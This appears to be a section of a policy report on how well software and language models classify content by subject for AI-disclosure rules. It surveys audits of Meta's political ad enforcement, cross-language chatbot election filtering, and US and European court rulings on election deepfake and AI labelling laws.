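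How well models recognise claims worth fact-checking depends heavily on the kind of text. The best fine-tuned model tested by Hyben and colleagues was right for 97% of formal claims but 87.5% of informal ones. Its accuracy fell to 87% in four languages not in its training data. Amatya and colleagues report overall scores of 0.83 to 0.86 in English for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 without correction, but those averages include the easier task of recognising claims not worth checking. On check-worthy claims alone, the models scored 0.63 to 0.76.

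Adding background information to claims sometimes helps. In *ContextClaim* (2026), it raised one model's accuracy by more than 12 percentage points on one dataset but lowered the same model's score on political claims.

Most health studies don't test whether models can recognise a text's subject. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) covers Facebook and Twitter messages about the HPV vaccine and heated tobacco. Models were 69% to 98% accurate at recognising whether a message encouraged a health risk or supported health, depending on the model, the topic and the platform. *RELIANCE* (2026) reports that three safety models were inconsistent in flagging questions about reproductive health. Recognising that a post is about vaccination should be easier than judging its attitude, but these figures don't measure how well models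 do it.

| Study | Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* | political or not | 500 hand-picked Facebook posts | 97% accuracy |
| Zu | political or not | 3,000 chatbot messages in many languages | 92% sensitivity, 79% specificity |
| *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* | nine topics | politicians' tweets in several language families | kappa 0.80 with people, 0.85 between people |
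| Li and Fang | 56 policy categories | 30,000 manifesto sentences, 32 languages | 48% exact category, 65% broad area |
| *The DSA's Blind Spot* | type of advertising | 113 TikTok videos | about 90% accuracy, 94.7% agreement between people |
| Hyben and colleagues | worth fact-checking or not | 18,444 claims, 16 languages | 92% fine-tuned, 79% prompted |
| Amatya and colleagues | worth fact-checking or not | 3,057 English claims and statements | overall score 0.83 to 0.86 for the largest models |
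| Majumdar and colleagues | breaks platform policy or not | 1,000 random Bluesky posts | precision 31% to 55%, sensitivity 58% to 67%; kappa 0.81 between people |

Only the study in the last row used a random sample of posts from a platform, and its results were the weakest. The others mostly used balanced or selected material, so we can't use their percentages to predict how many labels would be wrong on a live platform.

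Better models will probably raise some of these scores, but they can't settle disputes that the rule leaves open. In the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, agreement among people averaged an alpha of 0.61 on the seven clearer tasks, and all but the oldest of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with people. On the seven less clear tasks, agreement among people fell to 0.28 and the models' agreement with people fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

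## Where does classification by subject fail?

The longest record of sorting content by subject comes from political advertising. Facebook tightened its rules for political ads in 2018, and researchers have since repeatedly checked which ads it and its parent company, Meta, classify as political. These mistakes have different consequences from mistakes about AI labels, because Meta may remove an ad that it wrongly classifies as political. But Meta's category is close to the EU's "matters of public interest" because it also includes social issues such as health and the environment.

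### People disagree about what is political

Sosnovik and Goga (2021), in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, studied 54,600 Facebook ads that Americans saw between June 2018 and May 2020. Volunteers used a browser extension from the news organisation ProPublica to mark the ads in their feeds as political or not, without instructions. Each ad had at least three votes, and the volunteers disagreed on more than half of the ads.

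That figure would be much lower for advertising in general. ProPublica shared only ads that the advertiser or at least one volunteer had called political, which left out nearly all ads for shoes and phones. The remaining ads are roughly those that are hard to classify by subject.

Most of the disagreement concerned social issues. Of the declared ads that every volunteer called political, 86% were about a politician, a party or an election, while 75% of the declared ads that only a minority called political were about a social issue. ChildFund International, a charity, declared an appeal about a girl's hopes for her childhood as political, but no volunteer agreed.

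Sosnovik and Goga trained four classifiers, each on a different group's judgement of which ads are political. The sets of ads the four labelled political overlapped by 82% to 97%, so the choice of group changed the result.

Written instructions help, but some ads remain hard to classify. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), three researchers labeled 600 American ads strictly by Facebook's own definition. Their agreement was strong, with an alpha of 0.81, but even after discussing their differences they could not settle 23% of the ads that Facebook had flagged itself. Some were only incidentally political, such as a property listing that showed a candidate's yard sign. Others depended on whether an ad about a social issue "sought to influence public opinion". The EU's test, whether a matter merits public debate, is at least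 as open to interpretation.

### Facebook missed politicians and flagged car dealers

Le Pochat and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Facebook pages between July 2020 and February 2021. About 4.2 million of the ads were classified as political, and advertisers had declared more than 98% of those themselves. Facebook's software found the other 1.7% after the ads had started running. The system therefore depended almost entirely on advertisers' honesty.

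Within two weeks, Facebook's software flagged 72,678 ads that advertisers had not declared as political. It missed at least 116,963 more from pages that plainly belonged to politicians, parties or similar bodies, and caught only 4.9% of these pages' undeclared ads. Facebook's policy made every ad from such pages political, so recognising the page would have been enough to classify them correctly.

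Facebook wrongly flagged many ads as political. In a random sample of 300 flagged American ads, the researchers judged 166 (55%) not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. Between 22% and 45% of the flags were therefore right, depending on how the disputed ads are counted. Of the 166 wrong ones, 73 promoted ordinary products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's ad inviting people to look at its new models. Only six errors seemed to come from a misleading word, such as the name of a shop called Mayors.

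The audit could not cover ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. The company reported rejecting about 3.3 million American submissions from unauthorised advertisers before election day. Ads that get past a first check are harder to classify than average, so the system as a whole performed better than the audit's figures suggest.

A later study, *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), found a similar pattern in ads from 16 EU countries, using data that Meta has to publish under the Digital Services Act. More than 60% of the ads that Meta had moderated as political fell outside its own definition, and Meta caught only 7.7% of undeclared political ads. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms, reported in *No Embargo In Sight* (2024) that one pro-Russian campaign reached more than 38 million users in France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

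### After the platforms stopped selling political ads

After Meta and Google withdrew from political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, an ad's classification determined whether it could run on their platforms. Most large political advertisers disappeared from the platforms' public archives, but some kept advertising.

Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* that two researchers, Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou, searched the platforms' ad archives for the names of the parties and all 753 candidates in Cyprus's May 2026 parliamentary election. They found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta's services, many of them bought through candidates' official accounts. Meta removed fewer than 1% of these while they were running, and one candidate was still advertising after 19 violations. TikTok, which has banned political ads since 2019,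 carried 887. The researchers each spent about a month on the project. In the 30 hours after they met with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared.

Google had only one offending advertiser in Cyprus, with 15 ads. Carolan attributes the difference between Google and Meta to their checks. Meta asked buyers whether their ad was political and then looked at the content, while Google verified the identity behind the account. For a rule about candidates, a list of names seems to work better than a judgement about subject. A list would help much less with an ad about pensions from an unknown company.

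Hungary, which voted in April 2026, had the same problem with AI-generated videos. *The Houdini Ads* (Krekó and Molnár, 2026) describes 94 Meta ads that the National Resistance Movement, a group organised by the government, bought from October 2025 to promote nine such videos. One deepfake showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket, speaking incoherently. By mid-February Meta had labelled 89 of the ads as political, but the group had already spent at least €148,000 on them. The four most popular videos each had between 10 and 28 million views, while comparable videos without paid promotion had between 14,000 and 57,000. The late labels did little for people who had already watched the videos, though they helped researchers who study the archive.

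Meta's decisions were also inconsistent. The group promoted one video in 30 nearly identical versions, and at one point Meta had classified 21 of them as political and nine as not. Models that follow written rules may not fix this. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy supplied as a prompt cannot fully control what a model decides.

| Study | Ads examined | Flagged ads that were not political | Undeclared political ads caught |
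|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pochat and colleagues | 33.8 million worldwide, 2020–21 | 55% (US sample) | 4.9%, from clearly political pages |
| Bouchaud and Liénard | 16 EU countries | over 60% | 7.7% |
| Krekó and Molnár | 94 ads for AI videos, Hungary | not measured | 95%, after most of the money was spent |
| Carolan | 2,457 Meta ads, Cyprus | not measured | under 1% removed while running |

### News, health and charity ads

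Meta's EU ban also stopped ads that few people would call political. CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that Meta rejected French publishers' ads for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame. The newspaper *La Croix* had obtained Meta's certification for political and social-issue ads, as many outlets had, because it expected to need it under the new law. When the ban began, Meta automatically blocked certified accounts. *La Croix* was therefore worse off for having certified, and its ads came back after it gave up the certification.

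Some of these rejections followed the rule as Meta wrote it. Meta's (2025) guide to the ban covers ads that include "discussion" of a listed topic as well as advocacy, so a headline with a question about the future of public healthcare was in scope. The rejection of the gardening story was presumably a mistake that better software could prevent, but Meta would have to narrow its definition to allow the healthcare headline.

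Fact-checkers had similar trouble. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* (2026) reports that Meta at first approved none of the ads from Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking site. Meta later approved most of the site's ads about Croatian and European politics, but rejected every ad for its articles on President Trump's threats towards Greenland. If the aim was to keep political ads out of European elections, this is nearly the opposite of what Meta should have done.

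Charities have complained that the category is too broad. Philea (2025), an association of European foundations, objected that the ban would cover communications on health, the environment and civil rights, although the EU regulation was not aimed at charity appeals. CIVICUS Lens' *A regulation designed to make politics more transparent* makes the same point about campaigns for climate action, gender equality and minority rights. Both are warnings from affected groups, and neither counts rejected ads. Evidence on abortion is also anecdotal. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Meta's systems repeatedly mistook educational posts about abortion for violations of its general content rules. The cases come from people who answered a survey about censorship, so they can't show how common the error is.

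The boundary with commerce is just as uncertain. When Sosnovik and Goga paid people to sort ads by topic, some ads that volunteers had called political ended up under "health & fitness". The EU's text rule would require the same distinction between public health and lifestyle. A clinic's AI-written page on vaccination would clearly count as public health, but a supplement seller's page about "feeling your best" might count as lifestyle.

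A platform that can't tell which content a subject-based rule covers may ban the whole category. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) reports that in April and May 2019, faced with French rules, Google banned all ads in France with "informational content relating to a debate of general interest". This wording closely resembles the EU's "matters of public interest". Under a labelling duty, an unsure platform has the easier option of labelling everything, but the rule then no longer depends on topic in practice.

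### When a subject changes status

Suppose a shop publishes an AI-written description of a baby formula on Monday, and the manufacturer recalls the product on Thursday because of contamination. The page now bears on consumer safety even though its words haven't changed, so a software check that classified it correctly on Monday may be out of date.

Operators can re-check a classification, but they have to do it quickly. According to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Meta reviews ads monthly and sometimes reclassifies them. In Le Pochat and colleagues' data, half of all political ads ran for less than three days, so a monthly check would come too late for most of those short-lived ads. Meta would do better to keep a list of current recalls, outbreaks and disputes, and to re-check everything that mentions a new entry.

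Classification by subject can also flag too much. COVID-19 made ordinary health information politically sensitive within weeks, and 24 of the 166 wrongly flagged ads in the audit concerned the disease. One was a local news app's ad giving the number of new cases in a county. Facebook's definition excluded this ad because it didn't try to influence anyone, but such a notice is probably a matter of public interest under the EU definition, so a classifier built for one definition can't simply be reused for the other.

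### Satire and fiction

The National Resistance Movement also made an AI-generated cartoon in the style of a children's fairy tale. In it, a fox warns the animals living along the river Tisza that the opposition would impose a costly property tax. Tisza is also the name of an opposition party, so Hungarian viewers understood the reference at once. Meta's system let the ad run.

A topic test is hard to apply to this cartoon because the words are about animals and a river. A realism test doesn't cover it either, since nobody mistakes a talking fox for a recording. The realism test's result is easier to defend, because an AI label would have told viewers little. They needed the sponsor's name and a reliable account of the tax claim, and an AI disclosure duty supplies neither.

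Software can make the opposite mistake with works that are openly about politics. Documentary magazine reports that in December 2025 Meta rejected an ad for *Democracy Noir*, a documentary by Connie Field. Field said Meta had treated the film as political campaigning.

Realistic satire is harder for both tests. A parody account's fake interview with a minister contains the same names and claims as a deceptive one, but viewers who know the account won't be fooled. If somebody reposts the clip elsewhere without the account name that made the joke clear, new viewers may believe it, even though its subject hasn't changed. A classifier would need to consider the account and the audience as well as the clip, and even then its answer would often be a guess.

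### Performance across languages

Chatbot makers restricted answers about elections in 2024, which let researchers compare how one subject was filtered in many languages. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) found that Google's Gemini blocked 98% of election questions, while ChatGPT's web version had no extra election filter. Microsoft's Copilot filtered less than Gemini but more than ChatGPT, and its results varied by language.

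For the test, described in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask about the European or American elections, had them translated into nine other languages, and put each to Copilot twice. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. German has more speakers in the EU than almost any other language, so the number of speakers can't fully explain the differences.

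Three months later the researchers repeated part of the test in four languages. The gap had nearly closed, but only because the blocking rate had fallen to about 30% in all four, including English. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter had stopped detecting the questions or Microsoft had decided to block fewer. Outside pressure can also help. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, reports that its work on state elections in 2024 made Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German substantially more reliable.

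A newer and much larger test found more restriction in a less widely used language, whereas Copilot had restricted Greek less than English. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, put 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages, from 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. Models gave evasive or partial replies in 14.3% of German cases and 24.9% of Zulu cases. Replies on political content varied most from place to place. A lawmaker therefore can't assume that a subject filter will always be too lax, or always too strict, in less widely used languages.

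Refusals depend on both a model's ability to recognise a subject and the company's choice of what to do about it. Direct tests of classifiers also show gaps between languages, though the size of the gaps varies. In *PolyTruth* (2025), a study of disinformation detection, one older model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged 0.83 in languages with plenty of training data, such as Spanish and English, but 0.61 in a group that included Greek, Hungarian and Slovak. Another model, RemBERT, held up better, as did the best fact-checking model in Hyben and colleagues' test.

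On Facebook, the share of ads from political pages that went undeclared and undetected was 0.85% in the United States but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. Language can't fully explain the gap, since Spanish is Argentina's main language. Advertisers there may have declared fewer ads, and Facebook may have spent less on checking them.

The EU's labelling rule applies in 24 official languages. If platforms enforce it with software that classifies text by subject, the same AI-written article about a hospital closure could be labelled in English but not in Greek.

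### Rewording and self-declaration

A speaker who knows what triggers a classifier can avoid triggering it. SEE Check reports that Political Capital, the Hungarian institute where Krekó and Molnár work, analyzed 181 Facebook ads that 14 candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz, placed in January 2026. Meta classified 19 as political. The other 162 mostly left out party branding and promoted surveys, local events, government initiatives or the candidate as a person.

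CJR reports that Meta's guidance advised advertisers to rewrite headlines such as "Is socialism on the rise?" The article behind the headline stays the same. A publisher could similarly remove an AI label by changing the headline "Council votes to close hospital" to "What's changing on Station Road".

A disclosure duty based on subject is easier to evade by changing the content than one based on realism. Someone may be able to take the word "election" out of a post without making it any less deceptive, whereas making a fake look less real would escape a realism test but also spoil the deception.

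Self-declaration works when speakers lose little by declaring. Facebook paused political ads in the United States after the 2020 election, so advertisers could no longer run ads they declared as political. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ones. A label is a much lighter burden than a ban, so a disclosure duty should tempt fewer people to cheat. But candidates who expect voters to think less of them for using AI still have some reason not to disclose it.

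Sponsors who are hiding can't be expected to declare their ads. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* (2026) identified five anonymous operations that placed more than 450 political ads in the last weeks of the campaign. Some spread false claims about opinion polls just before the vote. The civil liberties group Liberties (2026) reports that influence in Hungary moved to undeclared ads, proxy pages, coordinated fake activity and paid influencers after the platforms withdrew.

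### Realism and AI origin are hard to judge too

These failures are not a strong argument against topic-based rules, because the alternatives are also unreliable. A realism test depends on whether the likely audience would be fooled, which people judge poorly. Many participants in Adena and colleagues' experiment took a real news photograph for an AI image. In Oregon, officials spent months considering whether a reasonable person could believe that a congresswoman had claws. The results of a realism test also change over time, though more slowly than those of a subject test, because viewers learn to expect fakes and generators improve.

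Every AI disclosure duty also depends on somebody knowing that AI was involved. If the maker doesn't declare it and the file has no mark, a platform has to detect it. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, about two in three deepfakes had no platform label. That figure reflects the companies' willingness to label as well as their ability to detect. Detection is probably worse for text, especially short passages.

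A subject test adds its own errors to those of AI detection. Suppose a platform recognises a third of the AI-made posts it carries, and its subject classifier recognises 90% of those in scope. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 30% of the posts that need a label will get one. If the subject classifier were only as good as Meta's was at finding undeclared political ads in the EU, the share would be under 3%. With a good subject classifier, most of the missed labels come from failures to detect AI, which would also affect a realism-based rule.

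A subject test can reduce one serious error, labeling genuine work as AI-generated. If a platform carries 900,000 genuine posts and its AI detector is wrong about 1% of them, it will falsely label 9,000. If it runs the detector only on the 2% of posts that concern matters of public interest, it will falsely label about 180. But those 180 would include press photographs and recordings of officials, where a false label does the most damage.

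Whether a file was made with AI is a matter of fact, which a machine-readable mark can record. Detection of ordinary AI content may improve over the next year, now that the EU's marking duty also covers older generators, though not detection of fakes made with tools that leave no mark. But a mark can't record whether a subject merits public debate, because people disagree about that and future news can change the answer.

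## Can a government lawfully single out a subject?

Even if a legislature defines "elections" or "public health" perfectly, it may not be allowed to limit a disclosure duty to that subject. In the United States, courts are suspicious of laws that apply to speech because of its subject, and federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. European courts ask whether a limit on speech is proportionate, and confining the limit to one subject can help the government's case.

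### How American courts test laws on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and it binds the states as well as Congress. Courts first classify the law, because the type of law determines how much the government has to prove.

The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's sign rules, that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, but a ban on loudspeaker messages about elections is content-based, even if legislators had good reasons for it. Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint-based laws, which favour one side of a debate. A law that requires people to say something is usually content-based too, because it changes what they say.

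| Test | Main use | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | content-based laws, including most compelled speech outside commerce | a compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Exacting scrutiny | disclosure of election spending | a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest |
| *Central Hudson* | commercial speech | a substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
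| *Zauderer* | factual notices in commercial speech | the notice is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

The test a court applies often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test for commercial speech. Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale. Campaign ads are paid for, but they count as political speech, which has the strongest protection.

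Courts usually apply exacting scrutiny to laws that require election ads to name their sponsors. The Supreme Court did so in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), when it upheld a federal rule of that kind. States would like courts to treat AI notices the same way.

### California's AB 2839

The California case began with a parody video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Governor Newsom denounced the video and signed AB 2839 that September, and Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case.

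AB 2839 covered realistic fakes about elections, such as those that showed a candidate saying something they never said and were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's electoral prospects. If they added a notice, candidates could publish fakes of themselves and satirists could publish parodies. The law was mainly a ban, because most other speakers could not make a deceptive fake legal by labelling it.

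John Mendez, a federal judge in the Eastern District of California, applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He found that the law singled out speech by topic, since it covered only candidates, officials and voting. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and by speaker, because it treated broadcasters and candidates more leniently than others.

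California passed the first part of the test because Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, citing the robocall that imitated President Biden. But the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. Public figures could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. California could have limited the law to false statements about when and where to vote, or to speech that actually intimidated voters. It could also have paid for public education or relied on fact-checking.

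The state argued that the notice on satire was a disclosure like those in campaign finance and should receive exacting scrutiny. Mendez refused to apply that standard because satire is creative work and the law dictated what satirists had to say. He wrote that compulsory disclaimers on parody "would kill the joke", and in many videos the notice would have filled the screen.

He also found the law too vague. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders might win over some voters and repel others, so its maker could not know whether it was likely to harm the candidate's prospects. The state's lawyer would not say at the hearing whether the law covered the Harris video.

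California offered to drop the rule on the size of the notice. Mendez replied that the law would then require labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes, which made it underinclusive compared with labelling deceptive content generally. A general duty might therefore be easier to defend on that point. But he was rejecting a change to a law that was mostly a ban, and he did not suggest that a general duty would survive strict scrutiny.

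The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. Another satirist might have to bring a new case or rely on the ruling as a defence.

Many other state laws share the features that Mendez criticised. Vermont's and Arizona's laws include conditions about harm to a candidate's reputation, which spare harmless content from labels but, on his reasoning, also make the laws viewpoint-based. Oregon's law also covers flattering fakes, so it avoids that objection, but whether it applies still depends on the topic.

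### Hawaii's law allowed any fake with a label

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to a labelling duty, because it let anyone publish a deceptive election fake that carried a notice. According to The Washington Times (2026), legislators had rejected requests for a satire exemption. Judge Shanlyn Park blocked the law on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect again for the election year.

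The state conceded that the law regulated speech by subject. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Park held that the notice was compelled speech, so exempting content that carried it did not save the law. A video had to show the notice throughout, in letters as large as its largest text. Anyone who altered existing material also had to cite the original source.

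Park suggested that Hawaii could enforce its existing ban on knowingly false information about the time, place or means of voting, and teach voters to recognise fakes. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help, but said it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that the First Amendment does not let a state sacrifice speech for efficiency.

Park also found the law too broad and too vague. It covered private messages to one person and any alteration by "digital technology", however small. It depended on the "risk" of harming a candidate, which prosecutors could judge by their own political preferences. Park did not think the law was viewpoint-based as written, but she expected it to be in practice, because people do not sue over fakes that help them. Her order bars the state officials from enforcing the law and, unlike the California order, is not limited on its face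 to the plaintiffs.

Both judges thought that answering falsehoods with facts was a workable alternative to restricting speech. In later cases, states could point to the evidence that fact-checks don't fully repair a smeared politician's reputation. But labels don't either, so a state would have to explain why its own notice would work better.

### Montana, Minnesota and New Mexico

Montana's 2025 anti-deepfakes law applies in the 60 days before voting and exempts satire. Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, describes mailers that added pride flags and pronoun badges to pictures of politicians. Candidates filed complaints under the law, which the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed on 20 August 2026 because the mailers were outlandish enough to be satire.

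On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the group behind the mailers planned to send more for the general election. A satire exemption gives speakers little security if officials decide what qualifies only after someone complains.

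According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters found the law content-based, viewpoint-based and not narrowly tailored. She protected only the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. An order limited in this way leaves the law in force against everyone else, so a group that has not sued may still be investigated.

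Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has survived so far, but no court has ruled that it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the statute, which covers fakes spread within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. On 9 February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused to grant Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, a preliminary injunction.

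Neither refusal concerned free speech itself. Kohls lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown that the law threatened him with a real injury (Moreno, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*, 2026). Franson did have standing, but she had waited 16 months to ask for urgent help (Mealey's, *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case*, 2026). A judge also denied X Corp., which owns the social network X, an early ruling against the law, finding that it had not shown standing (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

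New Mexico's case could test a labelling duty more directly. Its law requires a disclaimer on political ads that contain deceptive AI-made media. A separate offence of distributing deceptive media exempts satire only if it carries the disclaimer, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed on 11 August, criticises the disclaimer as "government-scripted".

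### Federal law can override state law

A state disclosure duty can also fail because it conflicts with federal law, even if the First Amendment allows it. This happened to AB 2655, California's law on election deepfakes on large platforms. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their briefs by March 2026.

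A duty on platforms therefore faces a legal risk that a duty on advertisers does not. Platforms might raise a similar objection to California's new AB 2713. However, that law requires them to pass on data already in a file, whereas AB 2655 required them to decide which posts were deceptive.

The White House order of December 2025 put more pressure on states by creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order is more likely to be used against disclosure duties on AI developers than against required notices on campaign ads.

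### Does a medium or realism test avoid the problem?

A law that covered every AI-generated video would not single out a topic or viewpoint. Its defenders could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), which concerned a rule that treated signs differently if they advertised something located elsewhere. The Supreme Court found the rule content-neutral, even though an inspector had to read a sign to apply it. By the same reasoning, a regulator could watch a video to check whether it looks real without making the law content-based.

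The counterargument is that "deceptive" is itself a judgement about content. To call a video deceptive, an official has to work out what it communicates and compare that with what happened. AB 2839 already had a realism test, covering only media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Mendez counted this test against the law because it separated permitted from forbidden speech by its supposed truth or falsity. He also relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude false speech in general from First Amendment protection.

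The neutrality argument is stronger for rules based on medium than for rules based on realism. Anyone can tell that a file is a video without understanding its message, and whether AI made it is a fact about its production. A realism test can depend only on whether something looks like a recording, or it can depend on whether viewers would form a false belief, which is much closer to judging the message.

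A disclosure duty that applies to every subject still compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, Hawaii and Montana, held that forcing people to convey a particular message is content-based regulation. It applied strict scrutiny to a transparency law because the speech the law required wasn't commercial. Under that precedent, a rule requiring a visible label on every AI-generated video would probably face strict scrutiny when applied to Kohls, just as an election rule would.

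The broad rule might then be harder to defend on tailoring, because the state would have to justify labels on holiday videos as well as on fake confessions. A narrow rule invites the objection that it singles out a subject and misses equally harmful fakes, so legislators can't fully answer one objection without strengthening the other.

Machine-readable marks are easier to defend than visible labels. Viewers of a parody don't see the watermark, so it can't spoil the joke, and the duty falls on the company that supplies the generator. But none of the rulings on election deepfakes concerned such marks, and a company could still argue that the state is forcing it to embed information.

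### What AI companies have to disclose

The closest test of duties on AI companies is a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 and that the case was before the Ninth Circuit by June.

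Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He thought they might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead and found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also warned that there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later.

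A California company that must mark its generator's output could therefore expect a more lenient test than the one AB 2839 failed. The analogy is imperfect because a training-data summary describes a product, whereas a visible label changes what a user publishes. The duty to offer users a visible label, which California dropped in September, fell between these two cases because users could decline the label.

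Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts, connect those facts to a product, and avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta* went against this advice by making social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, which the judges regarded as politically fraught topics. Under this advice, the label "AI-generated" is legally safer than "Misleading". But Wittenberg and colleagues found in experiments that a label with a warning reduced belief in fake images more than "AI-generated" alone, so the more effective wording may be harder to defend in court.

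### Why health advertising stands on firmer ground

A supplement ad with a synthetic doctor proposes a sale, so a state that requires a label on it is regulating commercial speech. The *Zauderer* test was made for labels like this one, which state a fact and correct a misleading impression. Even judges and businesses that want to limit the test to preventing deception would probably accept it here. A fake speech by a senator may be just as deceptive, but it isn't commercial speech because it doesn't propose a sale.

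Courts have applied the *Zauderer* test to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and radiation from mobile phones. They have still struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices in pregnancy centres, partly because they concerned abortion. A government would not take a side in such disputes by requiring a notice that a doctor is computer-generated, but it would by requiring a notice that AI medical advice is dangerous.

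The size of a required label also matters. In the Eastern District of California's order, Mendez cites an earlier appeals court ruling against a San Francisco rule whose required label would have taken up 20% of an advertisement. Viewers often overlook small labels, so a state needs a size that people notice but that doesn't crowd out the advertiser's message.

A disclosure duty doesn't avoid strict scrutiny just because it covers health. An unpaid blogger who uses AI to write about vaccines is taking part in public debate, so a duty to label the post would probably face it. AB 3030 has a better chance of a lenient test because its notices concern a service that a clinic provides to a patient, but *NIFLA* shows that a medical setting doesn't guarantee one.

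### Europe weighs the burden instead

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets states limit it only for listed aims, including health and the rights of others. Any limit must also be "necessary in a democratic society" and have a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee its effects. Judges weigh what the measure achieves against how much it restricts speech. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires proportionality, and the EU's Court of Justice would apply the Charter if someone challenged the AI Act's labelling duties.

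Neither text treats a law as suspect just because it names a subject. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on all paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban had blocked an animal rights group's commercial about primates. An American court would almost certainly have applied strict scrutiny to that ban. The European vote was nine to eight, though, and in 2001 the same court ruled against Switzerland for keeping an animal protection group's commercial off television under a similar ban.

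The EU's rule on AI-written text would fail the first American question, whether a law singles out a subject, because it applies only to "matters of public interest". Under a proportionality test, that limit helps to justify the rule because it exempts text that needs no label, such as recipes and horoscopes. The rule also bans nothing, requires only a short notice and lets publishers omit the notice if someone reviews the text.

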